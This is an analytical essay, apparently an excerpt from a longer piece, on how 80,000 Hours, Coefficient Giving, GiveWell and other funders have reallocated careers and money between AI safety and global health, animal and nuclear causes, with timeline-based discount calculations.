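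The vaccine applicant's estimate of success deserves the same suspicion. Before comparing the two projects, the foundation could ask malaria researchers to criticise the vaccine estimate and AI researchers to criticise the safety one, choosing people in each field who won't receive any of the money.

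## How career advisers and funders have acted

Some organisations have already had to choose between AI and other causes without reliable estimates of how much a grant reduces risk. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours moved nearly all its new work to AI. Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, more than tripled its spending on technical AI safety in 2025, then announced an even larger increase for global health.

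### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also produced new material on many other problems. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It thought that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that the risks were large and that few people were working on them. It also saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled.

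80,000 Hours argued that AI work outweighs other work, but did not claim that AI had made other causes worthless. When a critic pointed to the people and animals suffering now, a staff member replied that work to help them remained incredibly valuable, but that the organisation's "next marginal efforts" would do more good on AI.

How much 80,000 Hours changed each activity depended on how much staff time it took. Writing an article about another field leaves less time for articles about AI, so the organisation told readers to expect no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Listing a job in another field takes very little time, so the job board still includes such jobs, though they have to meet a higher standard. The old articles stay online, perhaps less prominently, and the general career guide was still due to appear as a book.

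Staff choose new projects by asking how much the work helps make AI go better, rather than how closely it relates to AI. This definition of AI work is broad, but staff can use it to rank projects because some help more than others. Limits on biological materials would probably count as AI work, and a hen campaign aimed at the people who train AI systems might too. Bed nets and the proof in pure mathematics almost certainly would not.

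The current version of 80,000 Hours' announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, still says that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI, because skills and circumstances also matter. It suggests that people in other fields check whether their plans fit their own AI timelines and consider projects that would produce results sooner.

The organisation acknowledged that its decision would leave other causes more neglected. It named Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good as alternatives, and invited others to start services for people who want to work on nuclear or biological risks unrelated to AI. Some money is available for this. *Updates on Open Philanthropy's Effective Giving & Careers Program* (Basnak and Snowden, 2025) reports that the programme had committed $28 million since July 2022 to help people use their donations and careers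 to improve human and animal lives. About 71% went to raising donations, which left at most $8 million for careers and everything else. Coefficient Giving is nearly tripling the programme's funding in 2026.

### When the forecast moved

Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours said in the announcement that AGI was plausible by 2030. It now says "within the next decade". In a footnote, it explains that it still considers 2030 plausible, but thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gives neither period a probability above half.

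The strategy stayed the same, which can make sense if AGI is expected only somewhat later. Suppose that someone who read the original announcement needed two years to retrain, and that work on AI safety is useful only until AGI arrives. That person would have three useful years if AGI arrives in 2030 and eight if it arrives in 2035. A somewhat later date therefore makes a career change more productive, although it also gives other people more time to enter the field. A much later date would weaken the case for moving now, because slow projects in other fields would be more likely to produce results before AGI arrives.

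Some readers had worried from the start about what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One asked whether 80,000 Hours had considered the damage to its credibility if AI plateaued at an impressive but not transformative level. Another replied that an organisation could also gain a great deal of credibility by correctly identifying the most important cause in history. Staff admitted that slow AI progress could hurt their reputation and reduce their impact, but said it would probably be better for the world.

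The reply is right that staying broad was also a bet, but the two mistakes may not be equally harmful. 80,000 Hours set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course and said it planned to identify warning signs, but its announcement gives no date or forecast that would trigger a reversal. An outsider therefore can't tell whether moving from 2030 to the next decade brought a reversal any closer.

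Another critic liked the new direction but wanted a separate organisation to pursue it. The critic argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building trust and a high search ranking, and that newer groups could not quickly replace its broad service. The critic added that if transformative AI was five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics needed to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

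80,000 Hours answered that it might still create a separate website, but that it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and audience. It felt its existing site didn't convey how urgent AI was. Its thirteen years of work make the old service hard to replace, but they also mean that a new AI service would take years to reach as many people, and there may not be enough time for that if timelines are short.

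### Coefficient Giving's budget

Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety since 2015 and gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Alexander Berger reported in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. Berger's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) gives the 2024 figure for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that specialises in global health. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an overview of funders, estimates the total for all AI safety work, including policy and training.

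| Coefficient Giving's funding | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | About $650 million | Over $1 billion | – |
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| All AI safety (bulletin's estimates) | – | $400 million | $1 billion |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $87 million | – | $1 billion |

(The 2024 total is worked out from the growth rate. A dash means there is no comparable figure.)

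Coefficient's spending on technical AI safety more than tripled in a year, but the extra $111 million was only about a third of the increase in its whole budget. It didn't need to close its health programmes to pay for it. In 2024 it also launched a fund of more than $100 million against lead poisoning, a problem unrelated to AI.

Berger says that Coefficient has historically tried to make the next dollar do equal good across projects within a cause, and sometimes across causes, as in the earlier split of $700 million between AI safety and vaccines. It also divides some of its budget by worldview, so the split between AI and health doesn't show which one its leaders think is better. Coefficient can't treat other donors' money, which came to over $200 million in 2025, as interchangeable because those donors have their own preferred causes, as Berger had explained a year earlier.

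The rise in technical AI safety came about because the work had become more tractable as well as more urgent. In early 2025 the team decided that better AI models had made safety experiments more productive. Researchers now had enough promising ideas to test and mainly lacked money and people. The year before, the team had spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic already use some of these tests.

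Berger's views had changed too. He had spent most of his time at Coefficient on global health and was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Smith (2026) also describes this history in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. For several years Berger half expected AI progress to slow down, but it didn't. He now treats continued fast progress as the default, though he notes that such expectations can also drive financial bubbles.

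The $1 billion estimate for AI safety in 2026 is uncertain. The bulletin describes many of its numbers as best guesses, and Berger warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. Coefficient's staff have limited time, and some will spend it helping to start organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028.

### A surge in health spending

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. The main reason, according to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), was that Coefficient expected Good Ventures and other donors to have much more to give in future. If more money is coming, opportunities as good as today's best will be harder to find later, so it makes sense to fund more of them this year. Charities also need time to hire and expand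 before they can use larger sums well.

Berger had written in March that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of new philanthropy. If he is right, AI is increasing the money available for bed nets, regardless of how it affects their value.

To spend faster, Coefficient lowered the standard its health grants have to meet. It used to require a year of healthy life for every $50 or so, and will now pay about $100. The bed nets in the earlier example save a child with 60 years ahead for $5,000, or one year of life for $83. They would have missed the old standard but they meet the new one. (Coefficient's real calculations are more complicated.)

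Transformative AI was a secondary reason for the surge. Coefficient expects that AI, if handled safely, could make the world so much richer that there will be less need for health charity. Although this would undercut the value of health giving, Coefficient concludes that it should spend its health money sooner, not that it should move the money elsewhere. Suppose there is an even chance that AI removes the need for such giving within six years, with the same chance each year. Money saved for another year then has to grow by about 12% to do as much expected good as it would now. If the even chance is spread over 24 years instead, 3% is enough. Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the health work, have different timelines, but for both, shorter timelines favour faster spending.

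A funder can use this argument to decide when to spend a fixed health budget, but not how large that budget should be relative to the AI safety budget.

By September the acceleration covered Coefficient Giving's whole health and wellbeing portfolio, which also includes farm animals. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that the expected new money depends on the value of some very volatile assets, the share their owners give away, and the share of those donations that goes to these causes. If each were half as large as expected, only an eighth of the money would arrive, and charities that had expanded in anticipation might have to shrink. Coefficient accepts this risk because it thinks the new money could just as easily be much larger than expected.

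### Planning health and animal work around AI

Coefficient Giving has done far less to change which health projects it funds. Its 2026 call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, says that the "vast majority" of Coefficient's work on health, science and growth isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI. The call offers $10 million to $30 million to start addressing this, which is 1 to 3% of what GiveWell's recommendations will receive.

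Several of the suggested projects address the slow steps between inventing a treatment and getting it to patients. Coefficient wants to hear from people who could build trial sites and strengthen regulators in poorer countries before new treatments arrive. It also suggests research into whether funders should give less to areas AI may speed up and more to removing the obstacles that will remain. Mousa, who presented the call on a forum for effective altruists, noted that health philanthropists have historically assumed the future will be fairly like the past.

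Coefficient makes a similar assumption when it estimates what its farm animal campaigns will achieve. Berger projects that reforms already won will improve the lives of another 10 billion animals over the next ten years, provided the reforms stay in place. If the animals benefit at a steady rate and AI makes the reforms irrelevant when it arrives, the expected number falls to about 5.9 billion with a median arrival six years away, and to 8.7 billion with a median 24 years away. Even the lower figure would be a large achievement, so short timelines alone don't mean Coefficient was wrong to fund this work.

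### GiveWell's discount rate

GiveWell approved $418 million in grants between February 2025 and January 2026 (GiveWell, 2026) and had planned to grant at least $500 million this year (GiveWell, *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026*, 2026). Because its estimates guide so much money, even a small adjustment for AI could matter.

In 2022 GiveWell discounted future benefits by 4% a year. Of this, 1.4 percentage points covered the chance that a catastrophe, political instability, a major economic change or a similar event would prevent the benefits. GiveWell gave no separate figure for AI. Even if all 1.4 points were for AI, they would imply only a 50% chance that AI would prevent the benefits within 49 years.

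A critic argued that this was far too low for anyone who shared the forecasts common among AI safety researchers. Starting from an even chance of transformative AI by 2040, the critic suggested a total discount of about 7%, which would cut the estimated value of deworming (treating children for parasitic worms) by about 45%. Much of that estimated value comes from higher earnings when the children grow up.

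Assuming a benefit that starts after 8 years and lasts for 40 roughly reproduces the critic's result. If the median arrival is 6 years away, the same benefit loses about 87% of its value. Bed nets lose much less, so short timelines would change GiveWell's ranking of health programmes as well as their overall value.

One commenter replied that transformative AI might take years to affect the poorest countries, so it could be too early to stop counting benefits when it arrives. The commenter also thought AI could make saving a life more valuable, since a child who survives malaria now might live much longer. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that applying a single discount to every health project would be a mistake. A funder could discount future earnings steeply and lives saved only mildly.

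Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, includes existential risk in its discount rate. A member of its research team explained in *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk* that Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over a century is equivalent to about 0.2% a year. The organisation's best-guess discount rate is 3.5%, mostly because of other factors, such as changes in how much good charities can do with a dollar. The allowance for existential catastrophe alone is about a sixtieth of the 11% a year implied by a median AI arrival six years away. Most of the possible discount comes from futures in which people survive but their circumstances change completely.

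GiveWell uses AI as a research tool. Its *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes asking a model for 20 to 30 criticisms of a research report, then having it select the 15 that were most original and most likely to affect the estimates. GiveWell could improve its figures for bed nets this way without taking a view on when transformative AI will arrive.

### The OpenAI Foundation and other catastrophic risks

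The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give when AI companies do well. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across four areas: life sciences, the economic effects of AI, AI resilience and support for communities. The bulletin guesses that $250 million will go to AI safety, the amount each area would get from an equal split.

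The foundation's work on AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people, so the amount spent on preventing an AI catastrophe could be much smaller than the total. For example, an excellent project to protect teenagers from chatbots would count towards the total but do almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

The foundation funds life sciences even though its wealth comes from a company trying to automate research. The grants can still bring results sooner, and they show that a funder can pay for medical research now even if it expects AI to transform medicine.

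The bulletin's estimates for all listed funders total about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, though some money may appear twice. Coefficient's share falls from nearly three-quarters to a little over half. The field would therefore depend less on one organisation's judgement, and each funder would have less reason to assume that a good AI project will fail without its support.

This growth does not extend to all other catastrophic risks. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors interested in effective altruism, is launching a Transformative AI Fund that for now will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where AI is involved. Its reasons were that it saw fewer opportunities elsewhere and that its staff had limited expertise, neither of which implies that nuclear war matters less than it did.

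A commenter said in 2025 that money for preventing nuclear war had fallen sharply. This fits Ord's report a year earlier that a foundation providing about 45% of the funding for nuclear arms reduction had pulled out. Neither report shows that the money went to AI. If nobody replaced that funding and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar for arms reduction now does about 1.8 times as much good as before. A funder who once narrowly preferred AI safety might have reason to reconsider.

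Biosecurity is in a better position because funders can support it both for its own sake and as protection against misuse of AI. Coefficient still has a team working on pandemics, and its work includes better protective equipment and ways to detect unfamiliar diseases. Governments have also been cutting development aid, which Berger gives as one reason Coefficient sees more good opportunities to help. Those cuts make some health work more neglected regardless of what happens with AI.

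### People changing fields

There is much less evidence about career changes than about funding. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* says that many effective altruists have switched to working on AI risk, but gives no figures. Its main criticism is that people who stay in other fields often plan as though transformative AI weren't coming. It doesn't argue that everyone should switch.

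The best numbers come from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient's first grant to the project that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows. According to Berger's 2026 letter, MATS now runs several cohorts of around 100 people a year, accepts 4 to 7% of applicants, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That is impressive, but some of these alumni would have entered the field anyway, and the figure doesn't show whether they left malaria research or ordinary software jobs.

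Those acceptance rates imply 1,400 to 2,500 applicants for each cohort of 100, more than the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Many applicants may be unsuitable, and some probably apply more than once, but plenty of people are willing to move into the field. Coefficient still has trouble hiring, partly because some candidates think they could do as much good working on safety at an AI company, where they might earn millions of dollars a year.

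A first-year university student who commented on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2060. The student thought that rushing through a degree to work on alignment would be right if AI arrived within five years, but would otherwise lead to shallow skills and little experience. The student preferred to keep studying and switch only after a clear signal, such as conservative forecasters predicting AGI before 2040. This plan avoids a rushed education if AI is slow to arrive, but a useful job in alignment might require a doctorate, and by the time cautious forecasters agree, there may be too few years left to finish one.
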